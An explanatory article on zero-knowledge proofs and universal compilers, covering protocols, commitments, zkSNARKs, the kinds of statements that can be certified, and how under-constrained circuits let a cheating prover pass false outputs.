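# Universal zero-knowledge compilers and the yes/no statements they can certify

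## What a zero-knowledge proof of a yes/no statement is

A zero-knowledge proof is a procedure by which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff defined it in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989; first version 1985). In *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, Blum (1986) explained the idea to mathematicians as an exchange of messages that provides "highly convincing (but not absolutely certain) evidence" that a theorem holds and that the prover has a proof of it, without revealing anything more about that proof.

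A universal zero-knowledge compiler makes such proofs for programs in general. It takes a program that outputs yes or no, within a limit on size and running time, and produces a proof that the program output yes, while keeping part of the input secret. The secret input might be a signed document, the weights of a machine-learning model, or a string that crashes a piece of software.

### The claim and the two parties

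*Succinct Non-Interactive Zero Knowledge for a von Neumann Architecture* (Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues, 2015) begins with a client that has a public input x and a server that has private data w. Both know a program F, and the client wants F(x, w). For instance, x is a query, w is a confidential database, and F runs the query on the database. The server sends back an answer z. The client can't tell whether z is right, and the server's owner doesn't want to hand over the database so the client can check.

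"What is the answer?" isn't a yes/no question, but once the server has named a z, "is z the answer?" is one. The claim becomes:

*there exists w such that F(x, w) = z.*

This public yes/no claim, including F, x and z, is the **statement**. The private data w that makes it true is the **witness**. The server, which makes the proof, is the **prover**, and the client, who checks it, is the **verifier**.

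One proof is obvious: send w and let the client run F. It is perfectly convincing, and it gives the whole database away.

The statement is also weaker than it looks, because it is true if any database would produce the answer z, even one that the server's owner made up. So F usually has to check something more about w, such as whether it matches a value that the owner published earlier. Hash functions, described below, make that check possible.

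### What the proof has to guarantee

Goldwasser and colleagues let the verifier toss coins and exchange messages with the prover, neither of which an ordinary written proof allows. This introduces a small chance of error, which the definition limits.

**Completeness** means that if the statement is true and both parties follow the procedure, the verifier accepts with probability close to 1. **Soundness** means that if the statement is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept with more than negligible probability. A probability is negligible if, for every constant k, it is below 1/nᵏ once the length n of the statement is large enough. Repeating the procedure reduces the error. The verifier doesn't need to trust the prover or know what software it runs, as long as the verifier's own coin tosses are random.

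Both conditions concern proofs that the answer is yes. Goldwasser and colleagues don't require that anyone be able to prove that the answer is no, so a client who never receives a valid proof can't conclude that the statement is false.

**Zero knowledge** is harder to define. "The verifier learns nothing" has to rule out learning w, one bit of w, or a hint that would speed up a search for w, and nobody can list every such case. The definition instead considers a record of everything the verifier sees during the exchange, including its own coin tosses. If the verifier could have produced an indistinguishable record on its own, knowing only that the statement is true, the exchange taught it nothing more. Formally, for every efficient strategy the verifier might follow, honest or dishonest, there must be an efficient program, called the **simulator**, that takes only the statement and outputs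 fake records that no efficient test can tell from real ones. The proof is *perfect* zero knowledge if the fakes follow exactly the same probability distribution as the real records, and *computational* zero knowledge if the distributions differ but no efficient test can detect the difference.

A zero-knowledge proof does not hide the statement being proved. The client sees z and can learn whatever z reveals about the database, as Ben-Sasson and colleagues also caution. A client who makes a thousand well-chosen queries could learn a lot about the database, even if every proof is flawless.

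Sometimes a prover must show that she knows a witness, not just that one exists. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2022) gives the example of Alice, who picks a random password and publishes a scrambled version from which nobody can feasibly recover a password. Later she wants to show that she is the person who published it. Proving that some password scrambles to this value wouldn't help, because that may be true of every value, whoever is proving it. She has to show that she knows such a password. A **proof of knowledge** gives this stronger guarantee. Its definition also uses a program, called an extractor, which can run the prover's software, rewind it to an earlier point and ask it a different question. If the extractor can get a witness this way whenever the prover can convince the verifier, then a convincing prover must have had the means to produce one.

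The last distinction is between a proof and an **argument**. A proof is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, while an argument is sound only against provers limited to a feasible amount of computation. With an argument, convincing "proofs" of false statements exist, but finding one would require breaking some piece of cryptography. The early papers on arguments called them interactive proofs, which *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) says created "an enormous amount of confusion". The short proofs that compilers produce are arguments, though nearly everyone still calls them proofs.

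### Three colours and ten edges

Goldreich and colleagues gave a protocol that meets all these conditions at once for an interesting statement, which isn't obviously possible. The protocol is simple enough to act out with boxes and keys.

A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them. A proper three-colouring gives each vertex one of three colours so that no edge has the same colour at both ends. The statement is that a public graph has a proper three-colouring, and the prover knows one. Each round goes as follows.

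1. The prover picks at random one of the six ways to swap the three colours around, applies it to the whole colouring, and locks each vertex's colour in its own box. The verifier gets all the boxes and none of the keys.
2. The verifier picks an edge at random.
3. The prover hands over the keys to the two boxes at the ends of that edge.
4. The verifier opens them. If they hold two different colours, the round is passed. If they hold anything else, the verifier rejects the proof.

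Every new round uses fresh boxes and a fresh shuffle of the colours. For a graph with m edges, the parties play m² rounds.

A cheating prover claims to have a proper three-colouring of a graph that has none. One such graph has five vertices in a ring and a sixth in the middle joined to all of them, which makes ten edges. The ring needs all three colours, so none is left for the middle. If the prover colours the ring red, blue, red, blue, green and the middle green, only the edge between the two green vertices is bad. The verifier picks that edge with probability 1/10, so the prover passes a round with probability 0.9. No cheating prover can do better on this graph, because at least one edge is bad however the boxes are filled. The chance of passing 100 rounds is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 37,600. In general, on a graph with m edges, a cheating prover passes all m² rounds with probability at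 most (1 − 1/m)^(m²), which is less than e⁻ᵐ.

In each round, an honest prover shows the verifier two different colours. Because the prover reshuffles the colours every round, all six ordered pairs of different colours are equally likely, whichever edge the verifier asked for, so the verifier could have got the same information by rolling a die. If the prover kept the same colours from round to round, the verifier would learn the colouring edge by edge.

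The simulator also works for a dishonest verifier, who might choose edges by a rule that depends on how the locked boxes look. It picks an edge at random, puts two different random colours in the boxes at its ends, and fills all the other boxes with junk. Then it runs the verifier's software to see which edge it selects. If that is the prepared edge, the simulator adds the round to the record. If not, it discards the round, rewinds the software and tries again. With ten edges, each round takes about ten tries, so faking a complete record of 100 rounds takes about a thousand. The fake differs from a real record only in the boxes that nobody opened. The verifier would have to see inside a locked box to tell the two records apart or to keep avoiding the prepared edge.

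So a program with no colouring can produce a record that looks perfect. A cheating prover can't do the same because it can't rewind the verifier. It must lock the boxes before it hears which edge the verifier has chosen, and it gets one try. This also explains Blum's title. The verifier can't use the record to convince a third person, who can't tell whether the boxes were locked before the questions were asked or a simulator produced the whole record.

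Rewinding also works on the prover, where it shows that the prover knows a colouring. If someone could stop the prover's software just after it has locked its boxes, then ask about each of the ten edges in turn, rewinding to that point each time, the answers would give a complete colouring.

The three-colouring protocol matters mainly because three-colouring is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every yes has a witness that a computer can check quickly (in time polynomial in the size of the question). "There exists w such that F(x, w) = z" is such a problem whenever F runs quickly and w isn't too long. Because three-colouring is NP-complete, a fast algorithm can turn any NP statement into a graph that has a proper three-colouring exactly when the statement is true.

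The translation first rewrites the run of the checking program as a logical formula over true/false variables, then turns the formula into a graph. The graph starts with a triangle whose corners must take three different colours in any proper colouring. These colours are called True, False and Neutral. Each variable gets one vertex for itself and one for its negation, joined to each other and to the Neutral corner, so one must be coloured True and the other False. Each clause becomes a small cluster of vertices that can be properly coloured only if at least one of the clause's terms is coloured True.

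The same procedure turns a witness w for the original statement into a colouring, so a prover who holds w needs only an ordinary computer. Goldreich and colleagues concluded that every problem in NP has a zero-knowledge proof if secure encryption exists. They noted that NP-completeness, which had mostly been used to show that problems were intractable, had a positive use here.

The question was therefore settled in principle, but the protocol takes far too much work to use in practice. Thaler gives 2⁻¹²⁸ as a typical target for the soundness error, and the ten-edge graph needs 843 rounds to reach it. The number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of edges, so a graph with a million edges needs about 89 million rounds, each with a new box for every vertex. Even a short program can translate into a graph of that size.

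### Hashes, commitments, Merkle trees and finite fields

Compilers keep the logic of the colouring protocol and replace its parts with better ones.

A **hash function** is a public procedure that turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length, commonly 256 bits. It is cryptographic if nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen value, or two inputs that give the same value (a collision). Collisions must exist because there are more inputs than values, but finding one by brute force takes around 2¹²⁸ attempts when the values are 256 bits long.

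A **commitment** is the digital version of the locked box. It is a short public value that fixes hidden data so that nobody can change it later. To commit to the colour 2, the prover can hash the 2 together with a long random string and send the result. To open the box, the prover reveals the 2 and the string, and the verifier hashes them again and compares the results. Without the random string, the verifier could discover the colour early by hashing 1, 2 and 3 and seeing which one matched.

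A good commitment is *hiding* (nobody can see its contents) and *binding* (the prover can't change them), but no scheme can be both against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If only one colour fits the commitment, such an opponent can try every colour with every random string until one matches. If several colours fit, an unlimited prover can open the commitment to any of them. Goldreich and colleagues chose commitments that only one colour fits, so their protocol is a true proof, and its secrecy depends on the encryption. Stinson's textbook *Cryptography* describes the opposite choice, perfectly hiding commitments, which make the same protocol an argument with perfect zero knowledge. This seems better for long-lived secrets, because a cheating prover has to break the binding while the protocol is running, whereas an eavesdropper can store the record and wait twenty years for someone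 to break the encryption.

A **Merkle tree** commits to many records at once. The owner hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. To open one record, the owner reveals it along with the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the path up to the root. For a database of about a million records (2²⁰), the path has 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Anyone who could open the same position to two different records would have found a collision. If the records are short or easy to guess, each needs its own random string, as the colours did.

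A published hash also strengthens the weak statement about the database. Thaler describes a hospital that publishes the hash of its patient records and later proves that it ran a particular analysis on them. The program F runs the analysis on w and checks that w hashes to the published value, so a made-up database fails the check.

The remaining ingredient is arithmetic in a **finite field**, a finite set of numbers in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division (except by zero) follow the usual rules. The whole numbers from 0 to 96 form a finite field if one replaces each result with its remainder on division by 97. Then 60 + 50 = 13 and 12 × 20 = 46. Division works because 97 is prime. For example, 5 × 39 = 195, which leaves remainder 1, so 39 acts as 1/5, and 7/5 = 7 × 39 = 79. Results need no rounding and never exceed a fixed size.

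Polynomials are useful mainly because two different ones agree at few points. Take two lists that differ in one entry, (4, 7, 1) and (4, 7, 2), and turn them into the polynomials 4t + 7t² + t³ and 4t + 7t² + 2t³. Their difference is t³, which is zero mod 97 only at t = 0. The two polynomials therefore disagree at 96 of the 97 possible values of t, so comparing them at one random value will almost certainly reveal that the lists differ. In general, two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. In the colouring protocol, a cheating prover's colouring may be wrong at only one edge out of a million. When the colouring is written as a polynomial, that error changes the value at almost every point, and with a large enough field a few random checks can replace millions of rounds.

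### From statement to short proof

A compiler rewrites a run of the program F as **constraints**, equations over a finite field that hold exactly when the program ran correctly. The set of constraints is also called a circuit. For the toy statement "24 is a square mod 97", the single constraint w × w = 24 is enough. The witness w = 11 satisfies it, since 121 leaves remainder 24, and so does w = 86. The first zero-knowledge proofs, by Goldwasser and colleagues, were for statements of this kind, but with a modulus whose prime factors the verifier doesn't know. Without those factors, nobody has a fast way to tell squares from non-squares. A real program gives thousands or millions of constraints, and the prover has to fill in every intermediate value of the computation as well as w.

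The prover then encodes these values as polynomials and commits to them, and the verifier checks the equations at random points. The remaining step is to remove the interaction between them. Goldreich and colleagues note that, under the original definition, a zero-knowledge proof can consist of a single message only if the verifier could have settled the question efficiently without help. Practical systems avoid this limit by using either a hash function in place of the verifier's coin tosses or a trusted setup, which generates public parameters once from secret randomness that someone must then destroy.

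The result is a **zkSNARK** (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge), a zero-knowledge proof that consists of one short message and is quick to check. The zkSNARKs that Ben-Sasson and colleagues describe are 288 bytes long at the 128-bit security level, and a desktop computer checks one in about five milliseconds, however long the original program ran. Because the verifier no longer asks questions, the prover can publish the proof once for anyone to check.

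## Which yes/no statements can be certified

A statement can be certified in practice if some witness w lets an ordinary program confirm it in feasible time. This is the NP condition again. It doesn't matter whether w took ten years to find or turned up by luck.

In practice, "feasible" has to mean something stricter than in complexity theory. The prover must express every step of the check as constraints, which can take thousands of times as much computation as running the check.

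### From one secret to a whole program

Suppose a city publishes the root of a Merkle tree of records on its licensed taxi drivers. Each record holds a licence number, a date of birth, a random string and the hash of a key that only the driver has. Short programs can check many statements about these records.

A driver can show **knowledge of a secret** by proving that she knows the key that hashes to a particular value. The program hashes w and compares the result with that value. As with Alice's password, this has to be a proof of knowledge.

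A driver who has given two taxi firms separate commitments to her licence number can prove **equality**, meaning that both commitments hide the same number. Her witness is the number and the two random strings used to make the commitments. The program recomputes both commitments from this witness, and neither firm learns the number.

To certify that someone meets a **threshold** such as a minimum age, the program subtracts their hidden date of birth from today's date and checks that the result is at least 18 years. Shelat (2026), in *Our latest Linux Foundation Europe donation will build a more private digital world*, gives this age check as a use for Google's Longfellow library, which works with digital IDs.

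To prove **membership** in the register, the prover supplies a record and its path as the witness, and the program recomputes the root from them. The verifier learns that some licensed driver made the proof, but not which one. *zk-agreements* (Liu and Green, 2025) uses the same check to show that a confidential contract is registered on a public ledger.

**Non-membership** takes a little more preparation. Say the city also publishes the root of a tree of suspended licence numbers, sorted in increasing order. A driver whose number is 5,210 can show that the tree has 5,198 and 5,233 in adjacent positions, which leaves no room for hers. All three numbers stay hidden. The argument fails if the tree isn't sorted, so the city should prove that it is by comparing every adjacent pair once.

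The work needed to prove a count depends on its wording. To prove that exactly 312 licences in the register have expired, the program has to read every record, because any record it skipped might be another expired one. To prove that at least 312 have expired, it needs to read only 312 expired records at different positions.

All of these are special cases of the statement *this program, run for at most T steps on some hidden input, outputs 1*. The limit T is needed because the compiler has to lay out a fixed number of constraints in advance, and no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Any run that stops fits within some T, but the choice of T gives the verifier a hint about how long the hidden run was.

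### Proving that real software has a bug

*Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) applies the general form to software vulnerabilities. Someone who finds a vulnerability can publish it, which puts users at risk, or tell only the vendor, who may ignore it. With the Cheesecloth compiler, the finder can instead prove publicly that the vulnerability exists without revealing the input that triggers it.

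The compiler translates the program's public source code into instructions for a very simple processor. The prover supplies the secret input and the processor's state after every step. The constraints check that each state follows from the one before and that each read from memory returns the value last written to that address. To simplify the memory check, the prover also supplies all the memory accesses sorted by address and time, so the constraints only have to compare adjacent entries. One flag marks the run as illegal if any check fails, and a second flag marks a violation. The verifier accepts only if the run ends with the first flag off and the second on.

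Most of the difficulty is in deciding what sets the second flag. For memory errors, an access to memory that the program doesn't currently have reserved sets it. In an ordinary run, a stray access may land in another reserved block and go unnoticed, so Cheesecloth lets the prover choose where each block sits. But a prover who could make blocks overlap could make a correct program appear to have a bug, so further constraints must rule out such layouts.

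Leaks of private data needed a different approach. Existing tools usually track whether secret data *may* reach an output, so they raise false alarms. Programmers can tolerate these, but a warning that might be false doesn't prove a leak. Cheesecloth's rules report a leak only when secret data must have reached an output, so they miss some real leaks.

| Program | Instructions | Steps run | Multiplications to check | Time | Data exchanged |
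|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT (image converter) | 3,000 | 5,000 | 27 million | 3 min 40 s | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg (audio and video) | 24,000 | 79,000 | 673 million | 1 h 22 min | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 340,000 | 1.3 million | 17 billion | 36 h 45 min | 460 GB |

Checking each step takes between 5,000 and 13,000 multiplications, and the OpenSSL proof took a day and a half on a 128-core server for a run that a normal processor finishes in about a millisecond. That run had already been cut from 25 million steps to 1.3 million, because the two parties agreed that some inputs were public and carried out that part of the computation in the open.

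The vendors had already fixed all three bugs, so these demonstrations show that the method works on real code but disclose no new bugs. The verifier still learns the type of bug, a bound on the number of steps and, for OpenSSL, a bound on the length of the malicious request. Cuéllar and colleagues leave open how to measure what such details reveal.

### When the answer is no

A vendor would much rather prove that *no* input triggers a bug, and this is a harder kind of statement.

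If the prover has committed to a particular w, the negative answer "F(w) = 0" is as easy to prove as "F(w) = 1", using a program that runs F and outputs 1 whenever F outputs 0. A driver could prove in this way that her record does *not* meet some requirement. Without the commitment, the prover could pick any w for which F(w) = 0.

No single w can prove the statement "no w exists with F(w) = 1". The program can try all 65,536 possibilities if w is 16 bits long, but it can't try them all if w is 256 bits long. Sometimes a shortcut exists, as with the sorted list of suspended licences, where two neighbouring entries show that a licence is missing from the whole list. But most complexity theorists expect that some statements of this kind have no short witness, although nobody has proved it. Every universal claim has this form, because "F is right on every input" means that no input exists on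 which F is wrong.

One way to deal with a universal claim is to prove a weaker one instead. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) designed quantum circuits for the main step of an attack on the signatures that protect most cryptocurrencies. They wanted to show how far the attack's resource requirements had fallen without publishing the circuits. For one of them, they proved that they had a circuit with a given hash that used at most 1,175 logical qubits, 17 million operations and 2.7 million gates of the most resource-intensive type, and that gave the right answer on 9,024 test inputs.

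A circuit that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs would pass 9,024 random tests with probability at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 2⁻¹³⁰. The prover can't choose easy tests, because a hash function generates them from the circuit. Changing the circuit produces new tests, so a cheating prover would have to try about 2¹³⁰ circuits. An error rate of up to 1% does little harm here, since it makes the full attack fail at most 1% of the time. Babbush and colleagues produced the proof with a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which proves that a program compiled for a standard processor ran correctly. The proof covered a run of several billion processor cycles.

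Two weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits showed that Google's original verifier would accept a proof of a false result that was better than Google's. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) presents this proof, for a circuit with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and none of the gates that are hardest to implement. The cryptography worked, but Google's checking program had bugs. On a specially made input, it miscounted the gates and allowed operations that a quantum computer can't perform. So the statement "there exists w that this program accepts" was true, but it didn't mean what Google had intended. Google repaired the program, and its own results stand. Trail of Bits concluded that such proofs "redistribute trust" from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers, proof systems and cryptographers.

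### Running a proof checker inside the proof

Where 99% isn't good enough, the prover can use a formal proof of the universal claim as the witness. A formal proof is written in steps small enough for a program to check, and the compiler turns a run of this proof checker into constraints, as it does with any other program. The zero-knowledge proof then shows that the prover has a valid formal proof, and so that the claim holds, without revealing the argument.

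Logical formulas give the simplest example. No assignment of the true/false variables a and b satisfies all four of the conditions "a or b", "not a or b", "a or not b" and "not a or not b". To prove this, we can combine the conditions in pairs. If "a or b" and "not a or b" both hold, then b must hold, whatever a is. Similarly, the other two give "not b". Combining "b" with "not b" leaves an empty condition, which no assignment can satisfy. This is a refutation by **resolution**. With two variables it is hardly quicker than trying all four assignments, but with several hundred variables, a refutation of a few thousand steps can replace a search too long to finish.

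Many practical questions fit this form. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026) applies it to checking whether two chip designs are equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for every input. The designer writes "the outputs differ" as a formula and proves that no input satisfies it.

ZKUNSAT, a system by Luo and colleagues, checks such refutations in zero knowledge. It writes each condition as a polynomial whose roots stand for the condition's terms, and the prover commits to the polynomials. The system checks each step through an equation between committed polynomials, which the prover fetches from a committed memory without revealing which ones.

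*Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of ZKUNSAT on refutations of 510 formulas from a 2002 competition. ZKUNSAT certified 220 and ran out of its 32 GB of memory on the other 290. The programs that find refutations often record a long chain of steps as a single line, but ZKUNSAT has to store a commitment to every intermediate result. The paper's method handles a whole chain at once. It first splits or pads the chains to the same length, because their original lengths would reveal something about the refutation. With chains of 16 steps, it certified 357 formulas. With chains of 32, it used less memory but certified only 339, because the extra padding pushed 50 formulas past the time limit of about seven hours.

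The verifier still learns the number of chains and the size of the largest condition. The prover must also fix the chain length without looking at the refutation and never change it, since rerunning the protocol with other lengths would gradually expose the original chains. These formulas are from 2002, and the researchers chose them partly because the system would have failed more often on current competition formulas. Some formulas are out of reach for any such method, such as the encoding of the claim that n + 1 pigeons can fit into n holes, one to a hole. This formula is unsatisfiable, but its shortest resolution refutation grows exponentially with n.

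Resolution handles a fixed number of true/false variables. Claims about infinitely many cases, such as "n + m = m + n for all whole numbers" or the correctness of a program on inputs of any length, require a richer language. One is Lean, in which mathematicians write proofs for a computer to check. Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024) built zkPi, the first zkSNARK for showing that one has a Lean proof of a public theorem. They suggest using it to show that a secret program is safe, since the Lean proof might reveal the program's source code.

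zkPi covers only part of Lean. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, instead took an existing checker for the full language and ran it in a zkVM. The theorem n + m = m + n took 16 minutes to prove, and the result was a 4 KB proof that takes 0.28 seconds to verify. Lean itself checks the original in 2.6 milliseconds, so secrecy is the only reason to do this. Without the zero-knowledge property the job took two minutes. Most of the remaining time goes on a final step whose cost doesn't depend on the theorem, so longer theorems should suffer proportionally less from it, though Wang and colleagues report timings for only three tiny ones.

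The proof is also not completely secret. The published data include an ordinary hash of the Lean proof, apparently with no random string mixed in, so anyone who guesses the proof can confirm the guess. This is a risk mainly for short proofs, because long and original ones are hard to guess.

### The theoretical ceiling

*Everything Provable is Provable in Zero-Knowledge* (Ben-Or, Goldreich and colleagues, 1988) shows that any yes/no statement with an interactive proof can also be proved in zero knowledge. The prover may have unlimited computing power, but the verifier needs only an ordinary computer. Like the result for three-colouring, this result assumes secure encryption.

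The construction starts from an interactive proof in which the verifier sends only coin tosses. The prover commits to each reply instead of sending it. At the end, it claims that the committed replies would have convinced the verifier. That claim is an NP statement, with the replies as its witness, so the prover can prove it with the colouring protocol.

Shamir later proved that interactive proofs exist for exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical PSPACE question is whether a player can force a win in a game, meaning that the player has a move such that, for every reply, there is a next move, and so on until the player wins. With true/false variables in place of moves, this question becomes a *quantified* formula. A complete winning strategy may be far too long to serve as a witness.

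Zero knowledge is therefore available for all these problems, but the prover has to compute its replies to the verifier. In the standard protocol, these replies are built from sums with a term for every assignment of the variables. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ assignments, and a machine that handled 10¹⁸ of them a second would need 40,000 years. The prover avoids this work for an NP statement because it already has the witness, but a general PSPACE statement has no short witness, so the prover must in effect solve the problem.

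In *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE*, Karthikeyan, Liu and colleagues (2025) got round the obstacle for some formulas by returning to proof checking and extending the resolution method to quantified formulas. Their system verified 328 of 351 test cases within 1.3 hours each, 72% of them in under 100 seconds. The test set excluded formulas if the solver had not produced a formal proof in time or if the proof was larger than 25 MB. The success rate therefore applies to formulas that happen to have a manageable witness, where the NP condition would lead us to expect success.

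### What lies outside any such proof

A program can only check data, and many things people want to know are not in the data.

Facts about the physical world are the clearest example of statements that a zero-knowledge proof can't certify. Liu and Green describe a rental agreement in which a tenant gets a deposit back if the conditions are met. An outside evaluator supplies the observations, and code in a protected part of a processor works out how fully the parties complied. The zero-knowledge proof shows that the contract is registered, so it still verifies if the evaluator falsely reports a broken window. A signature can show who made the report, but the verifier still has to decide whether to believe that person.

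Intentions cannot be certified for a similar reason. A landlord can prove that he signed a promise, but he has nothing a program could check to confirm that he means to keep it.

It is also impossible to prove in general that something didn't happen elsewhere. A company might run an analysis fifty times with different settings and publish a valid proof of the run it liked best. It might prove that one disk now contains only zeros while keeping a copy of the old contents on another. Proving that something didn't happen requires a complete public record. Liu and Green prevent anyone from settling the same contract twice by having each settlement publish a tag derived from the contract's secret, and the ledger rejects any tag it already contains. This works because a settlement counts only if it is on the ledger.

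A compiler can accept "safe" or "fair" only after someone has defined the word as a precise test. A lender could prove that, in a committed file of last year's applications, the approval rates for men and women differed by less than two percentage points. Someone else may think fairness means equal rates among applicants with equal incomes, and the same file may fail that test. Both tests are easy to write as programs, but proving that the file passes one doesn't show that it passes the other.

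## Turning a program into equations

The first half of a compiler turns source code into constraints. *zkFuzz* (Takahashi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two outputs of this step, a public list of constraints and a **witness generator**. The witness generator is an ordinary program that the prover runs on the real inputs to find the value of every variable in the constraints.

Only the constraints protect the verifier, because a cheating prover can swap in a witness generator of its own.

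### Loops, branches and comparisons

A variable in an equation can't change its value, so the compiler creates a new variable for each assignment, and x = x + 1 becomes x₂ = x₁ + 1. It also **unrolls** each loop, writing out the body once for every pass up to a fixed maximum. A loop with a maximum of 1,000 passes takes 1,000 copies of its body, even if it stops after four passes on a given input.

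Equations can't skip a branch either, so the circuit computes both sides and selects one with a bit c. If u is the result when the condition holds and v is the result when it doesn't, the output is v + c × (u − v), which equals u when c = 1 and v when c = 0. The prover has to do the work for both sides. The constraints for both sides must also have a solution, which causes trouble with code like "if x isn't 0, return 1/x, otherwise return 0". The obvious constraint for the first side, x × h = 1, has no solution when x = 0, so an honest prover couldn't complete the proof, even though the program doesn't use that side.

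The same constraint also lets the program check that x isn't zero. In *SoK*, a review of security flaws in zkSNARK software, Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024) use it to explain **hints**, values that the prover supplies because they are easier to check than to compute. For x = 5 mod 97, the hint is 39, which acts as 1/5. For x = 0, no hint works. Without a hint, the circuit could raise x to the power 96 and check that the result is 1, but this takes several multiplications instead of one, and more in a larger field.

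Square roots and division also work through hints, but the check has to be as strict as the programmer intended. An example circuit in the review takes a square root r from the prover and checks only that r × r = X, so with X = 24 mod 97, it accepts both 11 and 86.

Comparisons need more work, because a finite field has no natural ordering. Mod 97, the numbers 96 and −1 are the same, so "is s below zero?" has no meaning without a rule for which numbers count as negative. A compiler usually splits a number into bits and reads the answer from the top bit. Each bit takes a variable and a constraint, so comparing two 64-bit numbers takes about 65 constraints, while a processor needs one instruction.

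SHA-256, a very common hash function, takes many constraints for the same reason. It shuffles and combines the bits of 32-bit words. One of its basic operations is XOR, which outputs 1 when two bits differ. As an equation, the XOR of a and b is a + b − 2ab, so every pair of bits takes a multiplication. SHA-256 begins by stretching a 64-byte block into 64 words, which alone takes about 6,000 XORs of single bits. The whole block takes tens of thousands of constraints. Cryptographers have therefore designed hash functions, such as Poseidon, around field arithmetic. Poseidon's main step raises a number to the fifth power, which takes three multiplications (x², x⁴, x⁵), and a whole hash takes a few hundred. But if a document's issuer signed its SHA-256 hash, the circuit still has to compute SHA-256.

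Floating-point numbers are even worse. Each consists of a fraction and a power of two. To add two of them, a processor shifts one fraction to line it up with the other, adds, rounds, and shifts the result back. The shift distance depends on hidden values and can't be fixed in advance, so the circuit has to allow for every distance and select the right one. Most circuits avoid this through **quantisation**, which replaces floating-point numbers with small integers. With a scale of 100, 0.37 becomes 37. The product of two such numbers has a scale of 10,000, so it must be divided by 100 to restore the original scale. That division needs a hint for the quotient, another for the remainder, and a check that the remainder is below 100. Compilers for neural networks automate this.

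### One neuron, mod 97

A neuron in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called the bias, and commonly replaces a negative result with 0. With weights 3 and −2, bias 1, and inputs 4 and 5, the sum is s = 3 × 4 − 2 × 5 + 1 = 3, and the output is y = max(0, s) = 3. The weights and inputs are hidden.

Suppose the programmer knows that s always lies between −8 and 7. Then s + 8 lies between 0 and 15, which fits in four bits, and the top bit is 1 exactly when s is at least 0. Here s + 8 = 11, or 1011 in binary, so the bits d₃, d₂, d₁ and d₀ are 1, 0, 1 and 1. Multiplying s by the top bit, d₃, gives the output. Each bit d also needs the constraint d × (d − 1) = 0, which forces it to be 0 or 1 because a product in a field is zero only if one of its factors is zero.

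The table shows the check of every equation, first for an honest prover and then for one who wants the output to be 0. The weights −2 and −1 appear as 95 and 96.

| Constraint | Honest prover | Cheating prover |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ = w₁ × x₁ | 12 = 3 × 4 | 12 = 3 × 4 |
| p₂ = w₂ × x₂ | 87 = 95 × 5 | 87 = 95 × 5 |
| s = p₁ + p₂ + 1 | 3 = 12 + 87 + 1 | 3 = 12 + 87 + 1 |
| s + 8 = 8d₃ + 4d₂ + 2d₁ + d₀ | 11 = 8 + 0 + 2 + 1 | 11 = 0 + 0 + 0 + 11 |
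| y = d₃ × s | 3 = 1 × 3 | 0 = 0 × 3 |
| d₃ × (d₃ − 1) = 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 96 = 0 |
| d₂ × (d₂ − 1) = 0 | 0 × 96 = 0 | 0 × 96 = 0 |
| d₁ × (d₁ − 1) = 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 96 = 0 |
| d₀ × (d₀ − 1) = 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 11 × 10 = 13, **fails** |

The cheating prover has set the lowest "bit" to 11 and the others to 0. Only the last constraint, that each bit is 0 or 1, stops this. If the programmer forgets it, the false output 0 passes every remaining check, and the prover can make any other output pass too. For example, to get 50, the prover sets d₃ = 49 and d₀ = 7, because 8 × 49 + 7 = 399 = 11 and 49 × 3 = 147 = 50.

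Keeping the rule isn't always enough. Suppose a cautious programmer allows seven bits instead of four and splits s + 64. Seven bits can represent numbers up to 127, but the field stops at 96. If s = −40, then s + 64 is 24. Since 24 and 121 are equal mod 97, the prover can write out the bits of either. The top bit is 0 for 24 and 1 for 121, so a prover who chooses 121 gets the output −40 instead of 0, even though every bit is 0 or 1.

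### Missing constraints

A circuit is **under-constrained** if its equations have solutions that no correct run of the program could produce. The cryptography can't detect a false output from such a solution, because the output satisfies the equations. Ordinary tests don't reveal the fault either, because the honest witness generator computes the right values whether or not a constraint requires them. An **over-constrained** circuit instead rejects some correct runs, and an honest prover will probably notice when a proof fails.

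This is easy to get wrong in Circom, the most popular language for writing circuits. Its operator `<--` only assigns a value, while `<==` also adds a constraint. Takahashi and colleagues found a subtler mistake in a published Circom library. The circuit was supposed to halve a number x and round down. It took the result y from the prover, computed the remainder b = x − 2y, and checked that b was 0 or 1. For x = 7 in the field mod 11, the correct values are y = 3 and b = 1. But y = 9 and b = 0 also pass, because 7 divided by 2 is 9 in this field (7 − 18 = −11 = 0). The circuit also needed to limit the size of y.

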